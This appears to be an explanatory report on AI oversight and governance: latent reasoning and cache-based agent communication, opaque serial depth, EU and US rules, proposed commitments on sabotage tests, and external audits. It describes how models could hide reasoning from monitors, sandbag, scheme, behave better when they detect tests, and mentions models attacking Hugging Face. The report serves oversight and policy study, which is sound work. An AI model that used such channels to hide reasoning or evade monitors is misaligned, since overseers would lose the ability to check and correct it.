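- *Continual learning.* The developer keeps training the model on its conversations. Information from one customer's session can then reach other customers, and there is no single file to delete.

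Reusing a cache doesn't always add memory. Many systems save computation by keeping the entries for a prompt that several users share, such as a long set of instructions, but the model would have computed the same entries from that prompt. Chen and colleagues' system does add memory, because it inserts entries that depend on text missing from the new prompt.

An agent can also have a memory that nobody designed. If it can edit a company's code, for example, it can leave a comment in one session and read it in the next. To check whether an agent has memory, evaluators therefore need to list everything the agent can write to and later read, including shared documents and its own sent emails.

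A behavioural test can refute the company's claim but cannot easily confirm it. A tester could give the assistant a random 12-digit number and ask for it in a new session. The chance of guessing it is one in a trillion, so a correct answer would show that the system kept the number. A wrong answer would show much less, because the search might have missed the right conversation, or the assistant might have saved a summary that left the number out.

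### Memory that people cannot read

If an assistant keeps its notes as text, an overseer can search them for a customer's name, delete a line, or reword a passage and see whether the assistant still behaves the same way. The notes could contain a private code, but the overseer has simple ways to look for one. Information stored as key and value vectors, however, has no meaning apart from the weights that use them. An overseer can use a probe to search the vectors for the customer's name, but the probe detects only the forms it was trained to recognise.

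Deleting information from a cache is difficult too. Removing the entries for the customer's name may not be enough, because the model has already used them to compute the entries for later words. Chen and colleagues' results depend on this, since the entries they kept contained information from rounds they had discarded.

In one example, the model was asked which character the producer of the film *Mistress* played in *The Godfather Part II*. It answered wrongly after nine rounds without stored work, but gave the right answer, Vito Corleone, in one round when it had stored work to use. However, its written reasoning named the producer as Barry Primus, and the answer depends on the producer being Robert De Niro, so the reasoning doesn't explain the answer. The answer probably came from a stored record about De Niro's role, but a reader couldn't have worked that out from the new response alone.

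Some recent systems use caches to pass information between agents. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent passes its whole cache to the next, which can use it without processing the same material again. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents. The first three reason by feeding their final vectors back into the model and add the results to a shared cache. Only the fourth writes text. An overseer could rerun the first three agents and get the same vectors, but would have no text to read, whereas an ordinary cache comes with the text that produced it.

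Adding a short written message to a cache does not solve this problem. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes a system in which several agents each see part of the evidence, write a short message and pass their full cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. With a small Qwen model, the system answered 22 of 65 questions correctly, compared with 15 when the agents exchanged only text. This difference is statistically weak, though tests with a larger model and another set of questions showed a difference in the same direction. Removing one essential agent changed 10 of the 21 correct answers examined, so the coordinator was relying on what that agent had supplied. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question. Another agent checks the short messages, but it cannot tell whether a message agrees with the cache that comes with it.

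Opaque serial depth may not reveal this kind of communication. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that agents could exchange worrying amounts of hidden information through their caches while adding little to the longest chain of computation. The proposal therefore asks companies to disclose whether agents store shared memories as vectors and whether they receive parts of one another's caches.

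## Laws and commitments: regulate the design or the result

A rule for AI models needs a condition that someone can check. It may be about how much computation was used in training, how the model is built, or what the finished model can do. Current rules use all three, mostly for different purposes.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers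 of these models must publish safety information and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code largely lets companies decide which risks are acceptable, but it specifies what evidence they must use and what they must tell the regulator.

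| Rule | What it depends on | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | training above 10²⁵ operations | which models carry extra duties, unless the developer shows an exception |
| SB 53 | training above 10²⁶ operations | which developers have to publish and report |
| Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | capabilities | whether a company may go ahead with a model |
| Code of Practice, Measures 7.1 and 10.1 | architecture | nothing directly; the company has to describe it |

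The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It relies on internal controls and independent audits, and the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Congress is considering three bills that would go further. Each would have a new regulator set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The bills would therefore base the government's decisions on results, whereas SB 53 uses compute only to decide whose models need attention.

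### Training compute as a proxy

Suppose a company plans a looped model called Kestrel, with 25 billion weights in 32 layers that run eight times for every token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token: two to run the network and four to work out how to adjust it. A weight that runs eight times counts eight times. With 15 trillion tokens of text, training takes

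6 × 25 billion × 8 × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This puts Kestrel above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

A company can calculate its training compute before training starts, which is a large advantage over tests that need a finished model. An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran, and a run large enough to fall under the law is hard to hide. Compute is also a rough guide to capability, because more of it generally produces a better model when the methods stay the same. Small developers can see at once that the law doesn't apply to them, and nobody has to agree on which tests to use.

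But training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take a quarter of that in two years and fall below the threshold. A developer can also save compute by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. And a model may become more capable after training if it gets more compute when it runs. The Code treats this as a possible reason for a new risk assessment, but a threshold for training compute doesn't count it.

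Kestrel's loops make the threshold easy to avoid. The company could train with two loops for the first 90% of the text and with eight for the rest. That averages 2.6 loops per token and brings the total down to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold. The finished model would still run eight loops. It might use them less effectively than a model trained with eight throughout, but the threshold doesn't depend on that.

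Training compute is a particularly poor guide to how much reasoning a model can do unseen. The full-bandwidth transformer's design allows a chain of hidden computation hundreds of times longer than an ordinary transformer's. By the same rule of thumb, the version trained on 400 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the European threshold. A small experimental model like this one probably poses little danger itself. But under a law that applies only from 10²⁵ operations, regulators get no view of a design until a company has scaled it up.

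These are good arguments against treating compute as a measure of danger. They are weaker against using it to select models for closer study, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing dangerous models below the threshold is a more serious problem, and the Commission can add those individually only if it knows about them.

### How the EU Code uses architecture

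Under the Code, a company divides each risk into tiers and describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require. It has to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add "other suitable metrics", so it could include a limit on hidden computation, but only alongside capabilities. Every signatory has to define such tiers for four risks, including loss of control.

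Under the Code, architecture is mainly something companies have to report. Before releasing a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report that broadly describes the architecture and how it differs from the company's other models. The company also has to keep a detailed description for at least ten years and hand it over on request. The report has to cover anything that materially changes the risks. The Code's examples include a novel architecture that makes models much more capable or efficient, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

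Constantin points out that the AI Office therefore receives much of what Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report about monitorability. The public may learn far less, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

A description of the architecture matters more when a company wants an exemption. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the company must know enough about its architecture and other characteristics. The Code sets three conditions for the new model:

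- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk.

Suppose Kestrel replaces an ordinary 64-layer model and gets the same score on every benchmark. Equal scores are not enough for the exemption, because each token now passes through 32 × 8 = 256 layer applications instead of 64. After the debate over OpenAI's Astra, the company could hardly claim it had no way to foresee that the extra layer applications might make the model harder to oversee. It would have to explain why the risk stays the same or pay for the full assessment.

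This is a sensible use of evidence from design, because a change in architecture gives a reason to doubt that old test results still apply, even though it doesn't show that Kestrel is dangerous. The Code is also right not to grant a new model the exemption just because it has the same architecture as a safe model.

The word "known" is the weak point, because two models with identical layers can learn different mechanisms, and a company that never examines the activations won't know of any difference. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information, but it doesn't give a number.

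### Why no threshold rests on a learned mechanism

None of these rules sets a limit such as "the model must not represent a plan for sabotage in its activations". Researchers can already find some internal representations relevant to such a limit. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if they never appear in its output. They also changed these representations to study their role in the model's reasoning. A legal threshold would require more than a technique that works for the researchers who developed it.

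A regulation would first need a measurement that different laboratories would carry out in the same way. In Yavuz's test of the capital-city neurons, changing only the replacement values reversed the result, so the regulation would have to specify these values, the inputs and the size of effect that counts. These specifications may have to differ between models.

The inspector also needs to read and change the activations. The Code provides for this access "as appropriate" when teams evaluate a model, but people can disagree about when it is appropriate.

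The hardest requirement to meet is probably a tolerable error rate. A regulator might screen 200 models, ten of which contain a dangerous mechanism, with a test that detects nine in ten of the dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless ones. The test would flag nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and miss one dangerous model. Those results might be acceptable if a flag led to closer investigation, but if it led to a ban, the regulator would block about twice as many harmless models as dangerous ones.

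Nobody can yet supply the error rates for such a calculation. Estimating them would take a large collection of realistic models whose mechanisms researchers already know. Researchers can create such models by training in a mechanism on purpose, but a mechanism added this way may be easier to find than one that developed unintentionally. A legal limit would also tempt companies to train a model until the test found nothing, and the mechanism might survive in a form that the test can't detect.

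### A commitment tied to results

Evidence about mechanisms can still count under a rule that concerns something else. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion from before the Astra reports, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposes a commitment that would work this way. He argues as follows:

1. Companies defend the safety of their models mainly by arguing that the models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching them.
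2. This argument depends heavily on the chain of thought. Difficult sabotage requires written reasoning, and models are still poor at controlling what they write there.
3. Latent reasoning is harmful almost entirely because it would make sabotage easier to hide. The same is true of training that puts pressure on the chain of thought.
4. People who expect interpretability to make up for an unreadable chain of thought should be able to demonstrate this in tests.

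Hubinger concludes that companies should use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its ability. The test measures whether the model *could* fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. The monitor could use any interpretability methods the company uses in practice. He suggests starting with a joint statement by the companies, or with transparency, instead of a full ban.

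A company whose model failed could improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to read. The rule would also apply to ordinary transformers. If they became able to do difficult sabotage without writing down their reasoning, the company would have to find another way to detect it. One participant approves of this but notes that the rule partly limits capability, since models do more unwritten reasoning as the compute per token grows, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

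Each of the first three premises is open to challenge. Another participant asks how companies can still rely on the first one after their monitoring failed in recent incidents. *What is neuralese?*, a post from September 2026, mentions that OpenAI was apparently not paying attention to its monitors when its models attacked Hugging Face. A test with an attentive monitor is weak evidence about a company that ignores the alerts, so the commitment would have to cover how the company uses its monitor.

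OpenAI's own results for Astra have since weakened the second premise, because the model can do more without written reasoning and has much more control over what it writes. These changes make the chain of thought less reliable, but they are also a reason to adopt Hubinger's test, which would show whether monitors still work.

The third premise leaves out a possible harm. Some researchers think latent reasoning could make a model more likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. If so, keeping reasoning in text would have a benefit that a test of concealment doesn't measure.

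### A commitment on architecture

A critic in the same discussion would tentatively take Hubinger's commitment over none, but prefers a promise not to train models with latent reasoning. The main argument is about timing:

1. The results of sabotage tests need interpretation. People can disagree about how hard the testers should have tried, and about whether the results apply to real use.
2. The disagreement would come after staff had put enormous effort into a model that the company has strong reasons to use.
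3. Undoing a choice of architecture means repeating the training run. This is so expensive that the company would probably settle for a partial repair, such as a little fine-tuning.
4. The company would therefore tend to interpret doubtful results in favour of using the model. A rule on architecture applies before it has spent the money.

The critic also argues that tests cover only a few kinds of behaviour that people already know to look for, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody anticipated. A model might therefore pass every test even after its chain of thought had stopped revealing most of those problems, and an overseer who relied on the tests alone would overestimate its safety.

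One reply to the argument about timing is that it is easier to persuade a company to give up a promising architecture with evidence of harm than with only a suspicion. The critic agrees that evidence would help but doubts that it would arrive in time, because a new architecture might at first be no better at unwritten reasoning than the old one, yet improve faster from one generation to the next.

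Suppose unwritten reasoning improves by 20% per generation with the old design and 30% with the new one. The new design is then ahead by 8% after one generation, 17% after two and 27% after three. If tests can reliably detect only differences of 25% or more, the company will have built three generations of models before it has clear evidence. By then its software, hardware and staff may depend on the new design.

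The argument about coverage is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone, but a rule on architecture doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. One participant distinguishes two meanings of "neuralese". The first is written reasoning that training has made unreadable, which can happen in an ordinary transformer. The second is an architecture that allows hidden chains of computation of unlimited length. The participant considers the second less likely to become a problem but potentially much more dangerous, and thinks a ban on it is feasible because it has a precise mathematical definition.

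Another participant doubts that anyone could write enforceable rules against neuralese, because the term is so vague. The objection is strong against a ban on "unreadable reasoning", but much weaker against a limit on opaque serial depth as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it. People still have to agree on what counts as readable, but a rule could adopt Sheffield and colleagues' answer, which developers can apply before training.

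Supporters of latent reasoning sometimes reply that overseers will need better tools than the chain of thought anyway. *What is neuralese?* agrees but compares the choice to hiring someone for a high-stakes job. An employer can interview the candidate, or hire a research team that may one day learn to read intentions from brain scans. No employer would give up interviews before the scans worked, and even then they would want both. The comparison supports keeping readable reasoning for now, but doesn't settle how much hidden computation a model may do between written steps.

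### Both commitments, or verified reports

The critic asks whether companies could adopt both commitments. A ban on the most opaque designs would make companies somewhat less reliant on the tests and give interpretability researchers more time. The tests would apply to ordinary models that had learned to hide their reasoning. But because a model would have to satisfy both rules, companies would stop more of the dangerous models and also have to abandon more of the harmless ones.

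The critic also suggests a version without a pass mark. Companies would publish how well overseers can monitor the models used inside the company, and a third party would check the methods and the unredacted results. Companies would have less reason to manipulate the score because it wouldn't decide whether they may use a model. They could also include experimental tests that are too unreliable to be a condition for deployment. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak likewise calls it "robustly good" to develop such measures and use them in training and deployment decisions, whereas he thinks most other policies in this area involve difficult trade-offs.

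Redwood Research published a more detailed plan for disclosure on September 10, 2026, soon after the news about Astra. Companies would regularly report the approximate opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models. These are all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood notes that companies lose less by abandoning a design at the prototype stage, and outside researchers could learn how architecture affects monitorability before the products are released.

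The companies would publish their method for calculating depth and also apply it to open models. They could then report a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 in a similar way, but without a published method or a known baseline.

A third party would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the third party, could be enough. This method protects trade secrets but gives weaker evidence than reading the code, because employees can misunderstand a definition and few people may know the details of a secret prototype. It should work better against large deceptions. If a company reported a depth of 10,000 for a widely used model whose real depth was 500,000, many engineers would know the figure was false.

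Each company would also publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The policy would state in advance what evidence would convince the company that overseers can still monitor a risky design. This partly answers the critic's argument about timing, because the company would have to publish any later decision to lower its standard for a model it had already trained.

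Redwood offers another measure that doesn't require a description of the architecture. A company could compare how much a new method improves a model's performance without a chain of thought with how much it improves performance overall. A disproportionate gain without a chain of thought would be a warning sign, whether it came from the layers or from training. This measure can reveal changes that a calculation of depth misses, but it requires a trained model.

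### Kestrel under each rule

Kestrel shows how these rules can disagree about the same model. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

If Kestrel's vectors have 8,192 entries and it reads up to a million tokens, each layer application takes 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps. Its 256 layer applications then take 22,784 steps, compared with 5,696 for the ordinary 64-layer model it replaces. If companies agreed on a limit of 17,000 steps, Kestrel would exceed it, though no open model with a written chain of thought does.

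Suppose testers try hard to make Kestrel complete sabotage tasks unnoticed, and the monitor catches it every time. Kestrel then satisfies Hubinger's rule. If its later loops mostly repeat the same computation, as Huginn's did on short prompts, the depth limit would block a harmless model. But if the testers failed to bring out an ability that Kestrel would show in real work, Hubinger's rule would allow a dangerous model. We can't tell from the depth or the test score which is true.

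| | Training compute | Limit on depth | Sabotage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest answer | before training | before training | after training, or earlier for a prototype |
| How to check it | records of chips and hours | the code, or roughly through interviews | skilled testers with access to the model |
| How to game it | train with fewer loops; copy a stronger model | move information through channels that add little depth | test half-heartedly; train on the known tests |
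| Harmless models it catches | large models with no dangerous abilities | models that make little use of their depth | models that evade monitors only after unrealistic training |
| Dangerous models it misses | efficient models below the threshold | shallow models that hide or garble their written reasoning | models with abilities that the testers didn't bring out |

The depth limit is harder to game than the tests, but it has gaps. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would miss a switch by deeply recurrent models from exchanging text to exchanging vectors.

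A limit can also loosen over time. *What is neuralese?* reports that some researchers worry companies will weaken their commitments through a series of steps that each look reasonable. If a limit allows each new model to be twice as deep as the last, the fifth new model could be 32 times as deep as the original. Setting the limit relative to a fixed model prevents this, though someone will have to revise it as ordinary transformers slowly become deeper.

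Kestrel's developer could reduce the disagreement by testing earlier. Before the full training run, it could train small versions with one, two, four and eight loops and measure what each can do without written reasoning. It would publish in advance which results would make it give up the design. Exceeding the depth limit would then trigger these tests instead of an automatic ban, much as a model can lose its exemption under the EU Code if it has a new architecture. Small versions may not behave like the full model, so the company would still have to test Kestrel itself. It would also have to test the ordinary 64-layer model, because a depth of 5,696 doesn't prevent a model from learning to write misleading reasoning.

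## Audits: what an outsider can check

Kestrel's developer can test its prototypes, read its code and examine its activations. A regulator or customer who wants to verify the company's statements needs an independent auditor. The kind of access the company grants determines what the auditor can check.

An auditor who can only query Kestrel can discover that it writes working malware, but not how many loops it runs, since slow answers might mean many loops or a busy server. To find out, the auditor needs the code, or documents that describe it and engineers who know it. Even the engineers couldn't tell from the code whether Kestrel behaves well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. To investigate that, the auditor has to read and change the model's activations.

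| Claim about Kestrel | What the auditor needs | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot complete a sabotage task unnoticed | queries, without the usual safeguards | the company's test results |
| Its written reasoning shows what it is doing | the raw chain of thought | a summary of the reasoning |
| It runs eight loops | the code that runs in deployment | an interview or a signed statement |
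| Training never rewarded it for hiding its reasoning | training data, reward rules and logs | a signed statement |
| It behaves well because it recognises tests | activations the auditor can read and change | the company's interpretability results |

A company can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let an auditor run probes and interventions there, so the auditor doesn't need a copy. Companies guard the weights closely, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives the weights' commercial value and national security as reasons.

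The phrase "access to checkpoints" can be misleading, because an auditor may be able to query a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model's weights, without seeing the weights themselves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Through it, METR could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and read the raw chain of thought. This access supports claims about the model's behaviour, including its written reasoning, but reveals nothing about its activations.

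An auditor may also arrive too late to catch a problem. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. In another post, Apollo Research ranks access by how much of the training an evaluator sees, from querying intermediate checkpoints, through inspecting training data, to reviewing the process. Access to training is separate from access to activations, so an auditor could know a lot about a model's training and nothing about its learned mechanisms.

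### What OpenAI assured METR

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is an example of an audit that could not check everything. METR spent three weeks on the reasoning version of the model and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for its predecessor, o3. It concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or be able to copy itself and survive on its own.

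These conclusions would be wrong if GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed, or if OpenAI knew how to get much more out of it. METR therefore sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. In the model's system card, OpenAI summarises examples of what it told METR:

- Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- There was no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
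- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute.
- There was no particular reason to expect the model's reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.
- It knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance.

None of these statements describes the architecture. A company could truthfully make all six about a looped model if it believed the loops did not make the reasoning harder to monitor. Yet METR extended its conclusions to future models only if they involved "no meaningful risk-relevant changes to model affordances or architecture". OpenAI may have told METR more in private. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, says in a LessWrong comment that the public version leaves out further details and the checklist's exact wording,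 and that no redaction affected the conclusions.

In November 2025 METR used the same method for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that this model also had no risk-critical changes in its architecture. METR assumed that OpenAI's statements were true and wrote that it had "not independently verified" them. The published summary of the assurance on monitorability refers to GPT-5's reasoning instead of the new model's, presumably by mistake. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

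METR did have some evidence of its own that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. An AI monitor searched the reasoning from 51 runs for signs of this and raised seven alarms, all of which turned out to be false. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If the model had openly reasoned about underperforming in one run out of 50, the chance that the monitor would have caught none of them is

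(1 − 0.02 × 0.79)⁵¹ ≈ 44%

So the search could rule out a common behavior but not a rare one. METR also relied on the model's results being consistent with those of earlier models and with other benchmarks, which is stronger evidence against a large hidden ability. METR relied mostly on the assurances where it had no measurements, especially about the training.

METR had more material to compare in later reviews. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR's review. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. An auditor with several kinds of material can notice when an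 engineer's answer contradicts a document, but the engineers may be wrong about what a model has learned, and the documents may repeat their mistake.

### Attesting a design without showing it

A company may be willing to prove how deep Kestrel is but not to show anyone the code. One solution is to have people vouch for the figure, as Redwood Research proposes doing through interviews and whistleblowing. Because the figure depends on how the company calculates depth, Redwood wants any trick that lowers it to be applied also to the open models the company uses for comparison.

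Hardware offers another solution, called remote attestation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. To certify Kestrel's depth, the company and the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a public program that calculates opaque serial depth.
2. The company loads this program and Kestrel's code into the sealed area.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of each, a short number that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed a single character.
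4. The program calculates the depth, and the processor signs a message with the result and both fingerprints.
5. The auditor checks the signature and learns that code with a certain fingerprint has a depth of at most 22,784, without seeing the code.

The message does not prove that customers use this code. That would require the machines that serve Kestrel to produce signed fingerprints too, and the auditor to compare them. The message also does not cover anything outside the loaded code. If another program feeds Kestrel's final vectors back in or passes its cache to other agents, the certified depth is correct only for the model, not for the whole system. As with any measure of opaque serial depth, the figure also depends on what counts as readable, and the trained model may use only part of that depth.

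Audits also face practical difficulties. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attestation pilot that involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI, an AI auditing institute. The plan was to run the model entirely on layers from open-source libraries, but this took too much engineering. AVERI accepted that some proprietary code remained and that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so an auditor who distrusted Google would have gained less from it. Attestation added under 5% to the computation, according to figures from the chipmaker Nvidia, while legal agreements and code review required far more resources.

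The uninspected code matters most for a claim about the system's design, because a single unseen function could contain a loop. It matters less if the auditor only wants to know that a set of test questions all went to the same model. Attestation is therefore most useful when the parties first write down the exact claim and then check that the sealed area contains everything the claim depends on.

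### Auditing models with planted objectives

Attestation of the code cannot reveal an objective that the model's weights acquired in training. To test whether auditors can find such an objective, researchers deliberately train one into a model and see which auditors discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. When asked, it did not disclose this aim.

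Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| One | queries only | 0 of 1 |

The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Their success is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the training data included documents describing the errors the model exploited. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. A real company might have no document that explains its model's hidden aim, because nobody put the aim there on purpose.

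*AuditBench* (2026) compares methods on a larger scale. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only needed queries, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not improve the agent's success, apparently because the agent could not use that evidence well.

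The two results are compatible. Many planted behaviours show up in a model's answers if someone asks the right questions, so an agent that tries many questions will find them without examining the model's internal computations. In the hidden-objective game, the teams also had to explain several odd habits by a single aim. AuditBench tested an AI agent with particular tools, so human specialists might benefit more from interpretability than that agent did.

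Both studies may overestimate how well audits work on ordinary models. In AuditBench, the training method strongly affected how hard the behaviour was to find. Redwood considers a test realistic if the planted behaviour is at least as hard to audit as the behaviour of current commercial models. Redwood also wants auditors to explain what a model does, which motives and situations lead to it, and which training produced it. An auditor who finds only the behaviour can tell a company what to block but might not know where else the same motive will appear.

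Interpretability has a clearer advantage when a model may be behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports internal representations related to the suspicion that a situation is artificial. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. An auditor who could only query the model would have seen the better behaviour and could not have repeated the experiment. The suppression might also have disrupted something else, so the higher rate suggests that ordinary tests may understate misbehaviour, but it may not show how often the model misbehaves in real use.

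### "It has to write, and we read it"

Developers' risk reports combine several kinds of evidence in one argument. A common version is that a model could not carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, because it needs written reasoning for hard tasks and the company reads that reasoning. This argument also depends on unstated premises.

| Premise | Type of evidence | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
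| No hidden chain of computation is longer than a certain limit | design | the model may plan at length in its activations |
| Serious sabotage takes more than the model can do within that limit | tests without a chain of thought | the model needs to write nothing incriminating |
| The written reasoning reflects what the model is doing | monitorability tests, training records and interventions | the monitor reads a harmless story |
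| The monitor covers every use and recognises sabotage | system records and tests of the monitor | sabotage goes unflagged |
| Staff respond to alarms in time | records and drills | the company finds out afterwards |

Only the first premise rests on design, and someone who has read the code can settle it. Recent models, including Astra, have changed most on the second premise, and an auditor who checked only the layers would have missed that change.

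METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment relevant to the third premise. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. If a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice. This is encouraging, but it is behavioural evidence about 2025 models, which were worse at controlling their written reasoning. Researchers can test the premise more directly by changing a step in the written reasoning. If the answer does not change accordingly, the model may be reaching it some other way.

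The last two premises can fail even if everything about the model is as the company believes. Suppose the monitor covers 90% of Kestrel's uses and recognises 80% of the sabotage there, and staff stop 95% of what it flags. The company then stops

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68%

of attempts. If Kestrel can also carry out 30% of its attempts without writing anything revealing, the share falls to about 48%. Multiplying like this assumes that the failures are independent, which is optimistic. A model that learned to recognise weak monitoring, for example, might attempt sabotage only where the monitor was absent.

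A false second premise is particularly hard to notice because the monitor and the staff could both be performing perfectly. Tests of the monitor would not reveal the problem either if they used only examples in which the model had written out its plan.

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, which began as a pilot in November 2026, divides a similar argument into four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Training data bears on the first claim and behavioural tests on the second. The third depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is good evidence that there were none only if the monitors would have noticed one.

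### Embedded evaluators

In October 2026, evaluators began working inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

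Employee-like access should let an auditor ask an engineer how a model is built and check the answer against internal documents. It might also allow experiments on activations, depending on which employees' permissions the auditor gets. The auditor may not be able to publish all the findings, though. Anthropic gives information about compute and training as an example of what it can't share publicly, and details of an architecture could help competitors in the same way.

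*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under this arrangement, shows how much readers may have to take on trust. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot judge the redacted evidence for themselves.

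OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. It may provide resources including source code, technical documentation, checkpoints and discussions with engineers. The programme therefore allows for checks of the architecture, but the individual assessments have other aims.

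| Assessor at OpenAI | Main subject | Access to the design | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | subversion and whether monitors would detect it | researchers can provide context | not listed |
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs | not listed | yes |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | not listed | not listed |
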